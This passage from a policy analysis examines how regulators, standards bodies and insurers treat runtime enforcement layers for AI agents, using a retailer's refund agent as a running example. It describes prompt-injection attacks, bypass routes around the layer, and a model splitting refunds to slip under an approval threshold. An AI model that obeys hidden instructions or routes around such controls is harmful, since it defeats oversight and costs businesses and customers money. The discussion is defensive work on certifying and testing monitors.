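Spain's authority, the AEPD, is more specific in its guide to agents, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (February 2026). The guide adopts a "Rule of 2" that began in 2021 as a security rule for web browsers and that several authors have since adapted to agents. Under this rule, an agent without human supervision may do at most two of three things: process uncontrolled input, have access to sensitive information, and act automatically. The AEPD says nobody should allow, for example, an agent that reads any incoming email, can open the user's sensitive files and sends replies by itself.

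The AEPD considers any two of the three manageable, on conditions:

| What the agent has | The AEPD's condition | How the retailer could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled input and sensitive information | No automatic action without human supervision | A clerk approves every refund |
| Sensitive information and automatic action | Guarantees that the information is secure and unaltered | Customers choose an order and a reason from a menu, and the agent reads no free text or attachments |
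| Uncontrolled input and automatic action | No access to sensitive information or personal data | The agent reads the complaint after a filter has removed names and addresses, and sees no customer records |

The refund for the broken lamp fails this test. The agent reads a message in which a stranger could have hidden instructions, opens the customer's order record, and pays 45 euros without asking anyone. The enforcement layer checks the payment, but an automatic check is not human supervision. Every refund below the retailer's approval threshold of 200 euros fails for the same reason, and would still fail if the layer had a lower miss rate.

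A retailer could fairly object that the rule ignores how much harm is possible. Suppose the layer permits refunds only to the card that paid for the order, and lets the agent open only the logged-in customer's orders. A hidden instruction then couldn't make the agent send money to a stranger or reveal another customer's address through those tools. The worst outcome would be an undeserved refund, and that risk hardly justifies having a clerk review every small claim. Other parts of the guide support this objection. The AEPD calls the rule a general minimum focused on cybersecurity and a good starting point for analysis, and elsewhere it accepts autonomous execution where impact and risk are low. But it also describes the rule as a threshold that nobody should ever cross, and it lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval.

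Until the AEPD clarifies this, a cautious retailer would automate small refunds only for customers who use the menu, and would send any conversation in which the agent has read free text to a clerk. The layer could enforce this split by refusing automatic payment once free text appears in the agent's path. It would then help the retailer comply with the rule by bringing in a clerk when one is needed.

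The clerk's review has to be more than nominal. The AEPD asks whether reviewers have the authority to change the outcome, the training to assess it, freedom from pressure, and enough information and time for each case. It also lists shifting all responsibility to the user or the human supervisor as a separate threat. A company would be doing this if it sent clerks 500 requests a day and blamed them for the mistakes.

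The guide supports enforcement layers more directly in its list of possible measures, which includes strict formats and guardrails for the parameters of each tool call, and circuit breakers that stop an agent when it enters a loop or opens records on a mass scale. Companies can use these measures to reduce risk and as evidence of diligence, but the AEPD doesn't promise them lighter treatment in return. Although the guide isn't binding law, the AEPD, which wrote it, enforces the GDPR in Spain, so a company that ignores the guide should be able to explain why.

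A layer can also create data protection duties. Under the AEPD's analysis, an outside service that receives personal data as part of the retailer's processing is a processor, and the retailer needs a GDPR-compliant contract with it. The retailer must also tell customers about additional recipients of their data and be able to find a customer's details in the logs if she asks for them. If the retailer runs the layer on its own servers, it avoids adding a processor but still has the duties over the logs.

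Blocking can also raise an issue under Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejecting a claim for a lamp would rarely be significant enough. A customer would have a much stronger argument if the layer refused her claim for a 3,000-euro wheelchair and nobody reviewed the refusal. The retailer couldn't defend itself by calling the layer a safety measure.

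### Government security standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry standards and open protocols for agents and to advance research on their security and identity. The initiative imposes no duties on companies and gives them no credit for having an external runtime enforcement layer.

NIST's work on control overlays is closer to something a company could apply. NIST maintains a catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, which federal agencies must use and many companies follow by choice or under contract. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* launched the AI overlay project, whose use cases include single-agent and multi-agent systems. NIST's project page offers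 an annotated outline for predictive AI and still lists the two agent overlays among the proposed use cases.

Separate overlays for one agent and for several make sense, because a layer that checks each agent against its own permissions can miss harm that arises from their interaction, as with the bank's advisory and trading agents. But the overlays will protect only the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. They may help stop a fraudster from taking over the refund agent, but they are unlikely to cover a customer who lies about a lamp.

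Control AC-25 in the existing catalogue describes something very like an ideal enforcement layer. It calls for a "reference monitor" that enforces access rules and is "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be subject to analysis and testing". A layer is not tamperproof if the agent can edit its own rules, and it is not always invoked if a script can contact the payment provider directly. A short set of fixed rules could be small enough to analyse and test, but a large language model acting as judge could not, because nobody can analyse it completely. NIST includes ordinary access enforcement in all of its standard baselines but AC-25 in none, so an agency needs AC-25 only if it chooses to add it.

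The catalogue's companion volume on baselines also lets an agency replace a baseline control with a compensating one that offers equivalent or comparable protection, if the agency documents its reasons and accepts the remaining risk. This is more orderly than substitution under most sector rules, because a named official has to take responsibility for the exchange, but it still requires someone to know what counts as comparable protection.

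Singapore has moved faster with voluntary guidance, launching its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. The ministry's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assess and bound the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and enable users to act responsibly. An enforcement layer could help bound risks and serve as a technical control by limiting an agent to approved tools, and it could support human accountability by stopping the agent where a person must approve.

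According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary and organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company that follows the framework gets no legal protection, though it can show a court or customer that it took recognised precautions. Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* records that the Singaporean authority behind the framework had updated it by 20 May 2026. The update took four months, far less time than a legislature would need, and this speed is an advantage of guidance in a field where products change every few weeks.

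### Naming a control or demanding a result

These texts differ in legal force and in what they prescribe. Some specify a control that an organisation must have, while others specify a result and leave open how to achieve it.

| Text | Legal force | What it prescribes | What a layer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Law | A result: access no wider than approved work needs | Evidence |
| US model-risk guidance for banks | Guidance | Nothing for agents | None |
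| FINRA Rule 3110 | Binding rule | A result: reasonable supervision | Evidence |
| FINRA's suggestions on agents | Voluntary | Named controls, such as no access to payments | Evidence, if it keeps the agent out |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Law | A result, with an order of measures | Evidence, if the manufacturer specified the layer |
| IEC 62304 | Voluntary standard | A process that depends on the safety class | Partial exemption, through a lower class |
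| HIPAA Security Rule | Law | Named controls, such as access limits and activity records | Evidence, and in a few cases substitution |
| GDPR | Law | A result: appropriate protection | Evidence |
| AEPD's Rule of 2 | Guidance | A named control, human supervision, for one combination | None in place of the supervision |
| NIST's control catalogue | Binding on federal agencies | Named controls | Evidence, or substitution with documented reasons |
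| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Named types of control | Informal evidence |

If a regulation names a specific control, an inspector can check for it quickly, but a company can pass with an enforcement layer that does nothing. Microsoft's toolkit, for example, would satisfy the checklist item "enforcement layer installed" even with no rules loaded. A regulation that requires a result avoids this problem, but a small company then has to guess what would satisfy the regulator, and the regulator has to judge every design from scratch.

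Regulators have specified controls most successfully where the harmful action is easy to define. The SEC's market access rule, for example, requires brokers to run automatic checks on orders before they reach an exchange. A daily cap on refunds would be just as easy to define, and a regulator could require one without knowing anything about the agent. Where the harm is hard to define, as with harmful advice to a patient, a rule could instead list properties that the control must have, as AC-25 does, and require the company to test for them. An inspector would then ask for evidence that the company had tried to reach the payment system without going through the control, and for the result.

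## How an enforcement layer could be certified

Most regulators lack the time and technical skill to gather this evidence from scratch at every company. The usual solution is certification, in which a specialist tests something once and many others rely on the result. The value of a certificate for an enforcement layer depends on what the specialist tested.

### The product, the rule set and the running deployment

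A certificate could cover the product as the vendor sells it, the rules and settings the deployer adds, or the running deployment. These change at different speeds. The vendor may release a new version every few months, the retailer rewrites its refund rules before each sale, and its developers may change the agent's tools and keys on any working day.

Suppose the retailer buys a layer certified to apply rules correctly. The testers used a demonstration rule set because the retailer's own rules did not exist yet. If the retailer then forgets to limit refunds per customer, the customer who collects thirty refunds of 190 euros still gets 5,700 euros. The certificate is still accurate because the layer applied its rules correctly.

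An assessor who certified the retailer's rule set might have noticed the missing limit. But suppose a developer later gives the agent a second payment key to speed up Christmas returns, and calls with this key go straight to the payment provider. The rules haven't changed, but they no longer apply to refunds made with the second key. Only someone who examines the running deployment would discover this.

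Product certification is still worth having, because the retailer can't afford to analyse the vendor's code and it would be wasteful for a thousand customers each to pay for the same analysis. But an insurer or regulator might mistake a product certificate for evidence about a deployment. A deployment certificate should therefore list the exact versions of the product, rule set and model that the assessor examined, along with the agent's tools and keys, so that anyone can compare the list with what is running now.

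### Five claims and how to test them

| Claim | Main methods | A test in the retailer's case | What the test covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action passes through the layer | Architecture review, field audit | Match every refund in the bank records to a log entry | Running deployment |
| The layer applies its rules correctly | Formal verification, comparison of separate implementations | Search for any refund above 200 euros that passes without approval | Product and rule set |
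| The layer fails safely | Deliberate faults | Disconnect the order database and see whether refunds stop | Product and running deployment |
| Nobody can alter the logs undetected | Adversarial testing | Try to delete yesterday's entries with an administrator's login | Product and running deployment |
| The rules fit the hazards | Hazard analysis, field audit | Have an outsider review past fraud and a sample of allowed refunds | Rule set |

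An architecture review begins with a list of every route by which the agent can act. In the view of Nannini and colleagues, the provider's basic compliance task is to make an exhaustive inventory of an agent's actions, data flows and connected systems. The assessor finds out who or what holds each payment key, then tries to pay a refund from the agent's machine without going through the layer. System diagrams are often out of date, so the assessor should also check a month of payment records for refunds that have no entry in the layer's log, which would immediately reveal the Christmas key.

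To verify fixed rules formally, the assessor translates them into logic and has a program search for a counterexample, such as a 300-euro refund that passes without approval. If the search covers every possible input and finds nothing, the rules permit no such refund, and the assessor doesn't need to estimate a miss rate. The proof assumes that the facts reaching the rules are true, so it can't show that the order database is up to date. The method is also of little use for a layer that relies on a large language model as judge.

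Kahani and colleagues used an easier check on C-Trace, their monitor for data protection rules. They wrote the same policy three times: in Python for live enforcement, in a policy language that lets an outside auditor rerun stored conversations with standard tools, and in a temporal logic that a separate program can evaluate. The three versions agreed on every event. An assessor could ask vendors for something similar. If one version of the retailer's rule allowed refunds "up to 200 euros" and another "under 200 euros", they would give different results for a refund of exactly 200 euros. But agreement on recorded conversations is not a proof, and all three versions would share any mistake in the policy itself or in the data labels they receive. Certifiers should also insist on a procedure separate from the monitor for deciding whether each attack succeeded, as Kahani and colleagues used for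 C-Trace.

Testing safe failure involves fairly few faults, so an assessor can try them one at a time by loading an empty rule set, letting the approval service time out, and sending more calls than the layer can handle. For the retailer, the safe result is that refunds stop. For an agent that controls pressure in a gas network, blocking every command could be dangerous, because one of them might be needed to lower the pressure. The deployer must therefore define the safe state before the test.

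To link log entries cryptographically, each entry usually stores a hash, or short fingerprint, of the one before, so an edit to an old entry shows up as a mismatch. However, a person with full control of the log can recompute all the later hashes or delete the most recent entries. The company can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside it. An assessor should try to alter the log with the access of the retailer's own administrator, who may have the best reason to hide a mistake. The log should also include blocked actions, as C-Trace's audit record does, because without them nobody can count false blocks.

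The claim that the rules fit the hazards is the hardest of these to test, because it requires a judgment about the business. The assessor needs a list of ways the agent could harm someone. Whoever writes the list should not look at the rules first, or it will probably have the same gaps. For each hazard, the assessor then looks for a rule that addresses it. Someone who knows retail fraud will do this much better than a software tester, but two competent people may still disagree.

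### How many tests are enough?

For claims that a proof can't settle, an assessor needs a sample of harmful actions. If a layer misses a share p of them, the probability that it stops n independent ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an enforcement layer has no misses in 300 trials, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1 per cent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 trials without a miss. With one miss, the same two bounds require about 475 and 4,750 trials.

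For the scenario tested, 300 trials without a failure would support what process engineers call a risk reduction factor of about 100, and 30 would support a factor of 10. Software that decides in milliseconds can run that many trials quickly. The difficulty is designing trials that are valid evidence of the layer's reliability.

As with the benchmark attacks, only harmful actions that reach the layer count as trials. If a tester sends an agent 3,000 malicious messages, the model turns only 150 into harmful tool calls, and the layer blocks them all, the upper bound on the layer's miss rate is 2 per cent. The tester can avoid losing trials by sending harmful calls directly to the layer, but these may be less realistic than the calls an agent would produce.

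The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 300 test cases consist of 30 attacks, each worded ten ways, and the layer stops either all ten wordings of an attack or none. The sample then contains only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 9.5 per cent. If the layer's rules are fixed, sending the same call 300 times provides no more information than sending it once.

Retakes also make it easier for a layer to pass by chance. A layer with a true miss rate of 1 per cent has only a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 trials without a miss. If the vendor may try five times with fresh samples and publish the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to 22 per cent. The assessor should therefore publish the result of every attempt.

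Field data accumulate too slowly to replace constructed tests. If the retailer's agent proposes 10 harmful refunds among 10,000 a month, collecting 300 harmful ones takes two and a half years, and collecting 3,000 takes 25 years. Reviewing a random sample of allowed refunds is quicker, but it measures how many allowed refunds are harmful, not how many harmful refunds the layer misses. If all 300 refunds in a sample are legitimate, the retailer knows that probably fewer than 1 per cent of allowed refunds are harmful. But even if the layer had caught none of the 10 harmful refunds, a sample of 300 would contain no harmful ones about three times in four. An insurer can use such a sample to put a rough limit on losses, but nobody should present it as a measured miss rate.

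### When a certificate stops being valid

These calculations assume that future harmful actions will resemble the tested ones, but a fraudster who learns from each refusal will try something different. For attacks, a certificate should therefore report the details of the testing as well as a rate: how many people tried, for how long, with what tools, what they knew about the rules, and what they achieved. A result such as "three testers with the full rule set obtained no false refund in two weeks" can't go into a premium formula, but it gives a better idea of what an attacker would face.

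A new model can invalidate a miss rate even if nobody attacks. Suppose the layer misses 0.2 per cent of duplicate refunds but 20 per cent of large refunds that the agent has split to stay below the approval threshold. With the old model, only 1 per cent of harmful proposals are split refunds and the rest are duplicates, so the overall miss rate is 0.4 per cent. The new model is more resourceful, and half of its harmful proposals are split refunds. This raises the overall miss rate to 10.1 per cent, although the layer and its rules have not changed. Reporting a separate miss rate for each type of harmful action would make this risk visible in advance.

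Some changes should therefore trigger a new assessment, but it need not start from the beginning:

| Change | What the assessor should repeat |
|---|---|
| New or edited rule | The formal search and a replay of past conversations |
| New tool, key or source of facts | The search for ways around the layer, and the hazard list |
| New model in the agent | Adversarial tests and the miss rates for each type of action |
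| New version of the layer | Tests of rule application, safe failure and logs |
| Serious incident or newly discovered bypass | Whatever claim it contradicts, at every customer with the same weakness |

The retailer could automate the replay and run it before every sale. It also needs a contract requiring its suppliers to announce updates, because they may change a hosted model or layer without the retailer noticing. A certificate should have an expiry date, since attackers learn new methods even when the retailer changes nothing.

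### What the available standards cover

None of the standards that a company might use for certification is specific to enforcement layers.

| Standard | Subject | Status | Legal effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | A provider's quality management | In the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 | Presumption of conformity |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems | Draft | None yet |
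| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft | None yet |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft | None yet |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Published in 2023 | None |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Security threats to AI systems | Still a draft in May 2026 | None |
| AIUC-1 | AI agents | In use | None |

Once the Official Journal cites one of these European standards, known as harmonised standards, an authority must assume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Publication alone is not enough, because the European Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one AI Act standard had reached this stage. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the whole set.

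That one standard is EN 18286, which the Commission cited through an implementing decision recorded by Digital Policy Alert. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the enquiry draft of EN 18286, sets requirements for a provider's procedures for design, suppliers, changes and monitoring after sale. The firm that sells the recruitment agent could use the standard to show that it has a procedure for retesting the layer after an update. The presumption doesn't extend to the layer's effectiveness, because a firm with excellent procedures can still write a bad rule.

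CEN and CENELEC sent the three drafts in the table to their members for comment in May 2026. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is the most useful to an assessor. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) defines a control as a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of threats or attacks, which describes an enforcement layer well. Its table of contents lists adversarial testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, acceptance criteria and the events that should trigger tests.

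However, prEN 18282 covers only problems specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. It covers an agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a CV but not a payment key left unprotected in a file, and either problem can make a layer fail. The draft also deals with attacks, so it doesn't cover an agent that forgets it has already refunded a lamp. Nannini and colleagues, who worked from the January versions of the drafts, add that the main surveys of attacks on agents appeared too late for the drafting cycle. They cite a prediction by the research group The Future Society that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

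The logging draft could help check whether a certificate still applies to a running deployment. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) describes traceability as the ability to verify, from automatic logs, that a system is operating as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. If harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify and attribute it, which may take much longer than the Act's minimum of six months. An earlier title for this part also included transparency and human oversight, but the draft now covers only logging, so it provides no test of whether a recruiter's approval is meaningful oversight.

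CEN and CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) addresses whether controls fit the hazards, with clauses on verifying risk controls and testing in real conditions. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels. One provider could accept a miss rate of 1 per cent and a competitor 10 per cent, and both could follow the standard. Leaving the levels open makes sense for a standard that covers uses as different as recruitment and gas networks, but it means an insurer can't infer a level of protection from conformity alone.

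These drafts may also become standards without much revision. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional measure, that they could skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leave comments for the next version. Nannini and colleagues report that the decision applies to six of the most delayed drafts, which probably include these three. Even if someone pointed out in June that prEN 18282 should test for ways around an enforcement layer, the first edition may well lack such a test.

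The two ISO standards contribute less because neither provides a way to measure a layer's miss rate. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and auditors certify the organisation, not its agents. ISO/IEC 27090 offers guidance on security threats, which a tester could use to choose attacks.

### Is an enforcement layer a firewall?

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements, which include software. Its duty to report incidents and exploited vulnerabilities began on 11 September 2026, and its main obligations start on 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, but stricter rules apply to "important" products, which the Act divides into two classes.

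Identity management systems and software for managing privileged access belong to Class I. Manufacturers may assess these products themselves if they fully apply recognised standards or a suitable certification scheme, but otherwise need an outside assessor. Firewalls and intrusion prevention systems belong to Class II, which requires outside assessment unless the product is open-source and its manufacturer publishes the technical documentation.

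A product's core functionality determines its class. A network proxy that sits between the agent and the payment system and blocks requests that break the rules works much like a web application firewall. A layer whose main job is to issue agents with short-lived credentials resembles privileged access management. But some layers are libraries that run inside the program hosting the agent and check refunds against a business rule. They probably belong to neither class, because they don't filter network traffic or manage identities. Two products that enforce the same 200-euro limit could therefore face different assessments because of where they run. The Commission should say before December 2027 how it would classify these layers, because vendors could otherwise choose an architecture to avoid the outside assessor.

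Some layers may fall outside the Act. A retailer that writes a layer for its own use does not place a product on the market. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the Act covers cloud functions that support a product, such as remote management for a smart lock. The Act probably does not cover a layer that exists only as a cloud service, with no product on the customer's side. Whether it covers an open-source layer may depend on whether the developer supplies the layer commercially.

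The first standard under the Act appeared on 18 November 2026 and contains only generic security principles. More than 30 others are on the way. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, is drafting the one for firewalls as part of a set of seventeen, according to Nannini and colleagues. Even a demanding firewall standard would cover only the product as sold. Compliance could show a regulator that the vendor fixes vulnerabilities and protects updates, but the retailer would still be responsible for its rules and the Christmas key.

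### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up launched publicly in July 2025. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a sales listing for certification support, counts 51 requirements in the standard. *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, a page that promotes a testing tool, describes one of them, D003, as restricting unsafe tool calls. An enforcement layer is an obvious way to meet that requirement.

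The accounting firm Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, says auditors review production code, configuration and logs, then run thousands of adversarial prompts. They review operational controls annually, and technical testing takes place at least quarterly. This is more than most certificates require. Quarterly testing suits agents that change often, but a new model released the day after a test could still go untested for three months.

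The thousands of prompts test the whole agent, so a good result may be due more to a cautious model than to the enforcement layer. An insurer that wants to credit the layer separately would need to know how many prompts led to harmful tool calls. Preparation can also distort the results, because the promotional page offers 209 tests that companies can run before certification. If all 209 were independent harmful calls, a run with no failures would give an upper bound of 1.4 per cent on the failure rate. But if a vendor adjusts its product until it passes all 209, the tests no longer provide evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

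AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows to submit. The firm that rents out the refund agent could have it certified with the vendor's default settings. That certificate probably wouldn't cover the retailer's own refund rules and payment keys, so the retailer would need to check.

### Who certifies, and who pays?

An "audit" may not involve anyone outside the company. CEN's definition in the EN 18286 draft includes internal audits, and an external firm can carry out an internal audit on a company's behalf. Under the AI Act, the provider of the recruitment agent assesses its own conformity, because the Act doesn't require an outside body for that use. A regulator should therefore ask who examined the layer, and on whose behalf, before giving weight to the result.

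Outside assessors have a conflict of interest because the company they assess usually chooses and pays them. A vendor whose product fails can hire a more lenient firm next year. For ISO/IEC 42001, certification bodies can obtain accreditation from an organisation separate from the standard's authors. AIUC, by contrast, publishes AIUC-1, accredits the auditors and conducts the technical testing, while the auditor collects the other evidence and writes the report. Having AIUC do the testing makes it harder for vendors to shop for a lenient tester, but nobody outside the scheme checks whether AIUC's tests are good.

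In the Zeno.FM podcast *AIUC-1*, which features an AIUC co-founder and an auditor from the firm Schellman, AIUC's supporters reply that insurance linked to the certificate gives the tester a stake in the result. This is an advantage over an auditor who gets the same fee whether or not the agent later causes harm. The size of the stake depends on how much of any loss AIUC itself bears. A company that earns fees from certificates while other insurers pay most of the claims would still have a reason to certify generously.

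Ownership can also create conflicts of interest. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that Ben Mann, a founder of the AI developer Anthropic, took part in AIUC's $15 million funding round. AIUC should disclose his investment when it certifies an agent that uses an Anthropic model or competes with one, though the investment isn't evidence of bias.

A scheme could reduce these conflicts by assigning assessors at random and paying them a fixed fee from a common pool, so that a lenient assessor gains no customers. A second assessor could also repeat a sample of the tests. Assessors should not design the controls they later judge. Sensiba describes auditors working with a company throughout the process to gather evidence and identify gaps. Pointing out a missing refund limit is part of an auditor's job, but an auditor who writes the limit will find it hard to criticize it a year later. These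 measures raise the price of certification, so a small retailer might reasonably settle for a product certificate and its own monthly check of payments against the log.

The people who write the standards need scrutiny too, since vendors gain if the tests suit their designs. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission to make the bodies drafting AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). According to the Ombudsman, the complaint behind the request followed questions about CEN and CENELEC's transparency rules and the range of expertise on the drafting committee. For enforcement layers, the committee should at least publish which members sell them.

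## How cyber-insurers treat enforcement layers

An insurer can give an enforcement layer credit by adding a question to its application form and charging less to companies that answer yes. It doesn't need a certificate or a European standard to do this. If the layer turns out to be useless, the insurer loses money, so some writers on AI policy expect insurers to find out which safeguards work before regulators do. In 2026, though, many insurers were removing AI from their policies altogether.

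### How a control enters a policy

If the retailer applies for a policy that covers losses caused by its refund agent, it may have to state on the form whether software outside the model checks every refund. The underwriter, who decides whether to accept a risk and at what price, may give the answer little weight, but the retailer can lose its cover later if the answer was false. An underwriter who cares more about the layer can make it a condition of cover, or accept companies with or without one and consider it when setting the price.

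Warranties and exclusions matter after the policy starts. In a warranty, the retailer promises to keep the layer running all year. If a developer switches it off for a weekend, the insurer may owe nothing for that weekend's losses. In English law, under the Insurance Act 2015, the breach suspends cover only until the retailer fixes it, and the insurer generally can't use it to refuse a loss unrelated to the layer. Other legal systems can be harsher. An exclusion can be narrower than a warranty. The policy might cover the agent but exclude refunds that never passed through the layer, such as those made with a second payment key that a developer added for Christmas.

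*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should require sound AI risk management before they offer full cover, instead of excluding AI.

An insurer that uses an enforcement layer as a price factor has to estimate how much the layer reduces losses, and a wrong estimate can be expensive. In the earlier example, harmful refunds cost the retailer 7,400 euros a year without a layer and 3,980 with one. The reduction was not larger because the agent and the layer shared an outdated policy document. If the insurer expects to spend 60 cents of each premium euro on claims, and there is no deductible, the right premium falls from about 12,300 euros to 6,600. An insurer that believed the vendor's 5 per cent miss rate would expect losses of only 370 euros, charge about 620, and pay out more than six times that amount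 in an ordinary year.

### Which policy would pay for a wrongful refund?

Cyber insurance covers losses from security failures, such as stolen data or ransomware. Professional liability insurance covers claims by clients over faulty services, and technology companies buy a version called technology errors and omissions. General liability insurance covers bodily injury, damage to tangible property and some advertising injuries. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) compares these policies with the ways agents cause losses. Cyber policies usually require a security breach or something similar, so an AI failure without one may fall outside the core cover.

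The table applies this to two refunds that the layer allowed. Crime insurance, which insures against theft and certain kinds of fraud, might also cover the losses. Coverage in each case would depend on the policy's wording.

| Policy | A customer lies about a broken lamp | A hidden instruction sends another customer's refund to a fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Probably nothing, because nobody broke in | Open to dispute, because the agent had permission to pay |
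| Professional liability | Nothing, because nobody has a claim against the retailer | Possible if the customer claims and the policy covers complaint handling |
| General liability | Nothing, because the loss is only money | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Crime | Open to dispute, because the retailer paid voluntarily | Open to dispute, because the fraudster deceived software, not an employee |

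The dispute over cyber cover is about whether tricking a model with hidden instructions counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System", a question Leung, Zhang and colleagues raise in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). An insurer could say that nobody gained access, since the agent used its own key as the retailer intended. According to Rosanes, in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, standard cyber policies commonly pay when criminals use AI to attack a company, but they typically exclude or do not address harm done by the company's own AI tools.

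If the retailer rented the agent, it could claim against the software firm, whose errors and omissions policy would be the most natural one to cover the loss. The firm would probably reply that the retailer had set up the agent badly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report led by AIUC, the publisher of the AIUC-1 standard, predicts such disputes, as Rosanes describes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

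Even a policy that clearly covers wrongful refunds may pay nothing for them, depending on how it counts losses. Suppose the retailer bears the first 10,000 euros of each loss, and a missing rule lets the agent pay 10,000 wrongful refunds of 190 euros. The insurer owes nothing if each refund is a separate loss, but 1.89 million euros if they are one loss with a common cause. A policy for agents should therefore state how to count repeated mistakes. The layer's log could help establish a common cause by showing that the same version of the rules allowed all 10,000 refunds.

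### Exclusions, questions and missing prices

Most American insurers build their general liability policies from standard forms by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Since 1 January 2026, optional ISO endorsements have let insurers exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. More than 60 insurance groups have filed for AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of insurers' requests, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the think tank CSIS.

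The new exclusions hardly affect the retailer, because general liability insurance wouldn't have paid for a wrongful refund anyway. They matter much more to a factory whose agent directs a robot that injures a worker. A flat exclusion applies however well the factory's enforcement layer works. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, filed even broader wording that bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, this could leave a company without cover because the enforcement layer itself contains a learned classifier. In July 2026, Verisk confirmed it was drafting exclusions for agents as well.

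Other policies are changing less visibly. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may reduce cover by revising definitions and base forms, without adding an obvious AI exclusion, and that each type of policy may shrink separately until none covers a given loss. Rosanes reports that professional liability insurers moved during 2025 from not mentioning AI to using either explicit warranties or absolute exclusions. The AIUC report estimates that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents may come from conventional policies that were not designed for them. AIUC sells specialist AI cover, so it benefits if this estimate alarms companies and insurers, but insurers' rush to exclude AI suggests that they share the concern.

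A small market offers explicit cover for AI. Munich Re's aiSure pays when a model falls short of an agreed level of performance. Armilla, which sells liability cover for AI errors, requires ongoing assessments of model quality, according to *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* from Risk & Insurance. AIUC ties its cover to the AIUC-1 certificate. Such specialist products cover only up to $25 million to $50 million per customer.

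Underwriters at Beazley, a London-based insurer, require applicants to answer structured questions about AI governance before they can get cover, according to Allen. Zhu proposes more detailed questions, first about what an agent may do, such as start payments or change records, and then about how well approval steps, narrow permissions, logs and ways to reverse an action limit the danger. An agent's permissions would affect the price of cover more than the company's revenue would. It makes sense to ask about permissions first, because a layer that checks payments deserves no discount if the agent cannot make payments.

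*AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a November 2026 warning from the insurance broker Lockton that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective. An insurer that gives a discount for human approval should check whether the people approving transactions still read them. That doesn't mean it should give the discount for an enforcement layer instead, since nobody has compared enforcement layers with human approval in normal work.

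No insurer seems to have published a clause that credits an enforcement layer, or a comparison of premiums with and without one. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, mostly using marketing material and public filings because the contracts are rarely available. They found that current products do not appear to base prices directly on an agent's configuration. Their main example is an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with outsiders, much the same combination that Spain's data protection authority warns against. Insurers could already ask applicants about this combination. Any company that tells a regulator its layer "reduces insurance costs" should have to show insurance quotes with and without the layer.

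### The precedent of multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. It is the best-known case of a single control that changed cyber insurance. Ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, and insurers that had asked few questions began to lose money. By 2022, many American insurers refused or severely restricted cover for companies without MFA on email, remote access and administrators' accounts. Insurers got companies to install MFA, but only after losing money on claims.

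Microsoft researchers reported in 2023 that multi-factor authentication (MFA) cut the risk of an account being compromised by more than 99 per cent. In the same year, the broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their insurance claims. It found that companies using MFA for all remote access, administrators' accounts and sensitive data were only 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack, a figure process engineers would call the risk reduction factor.

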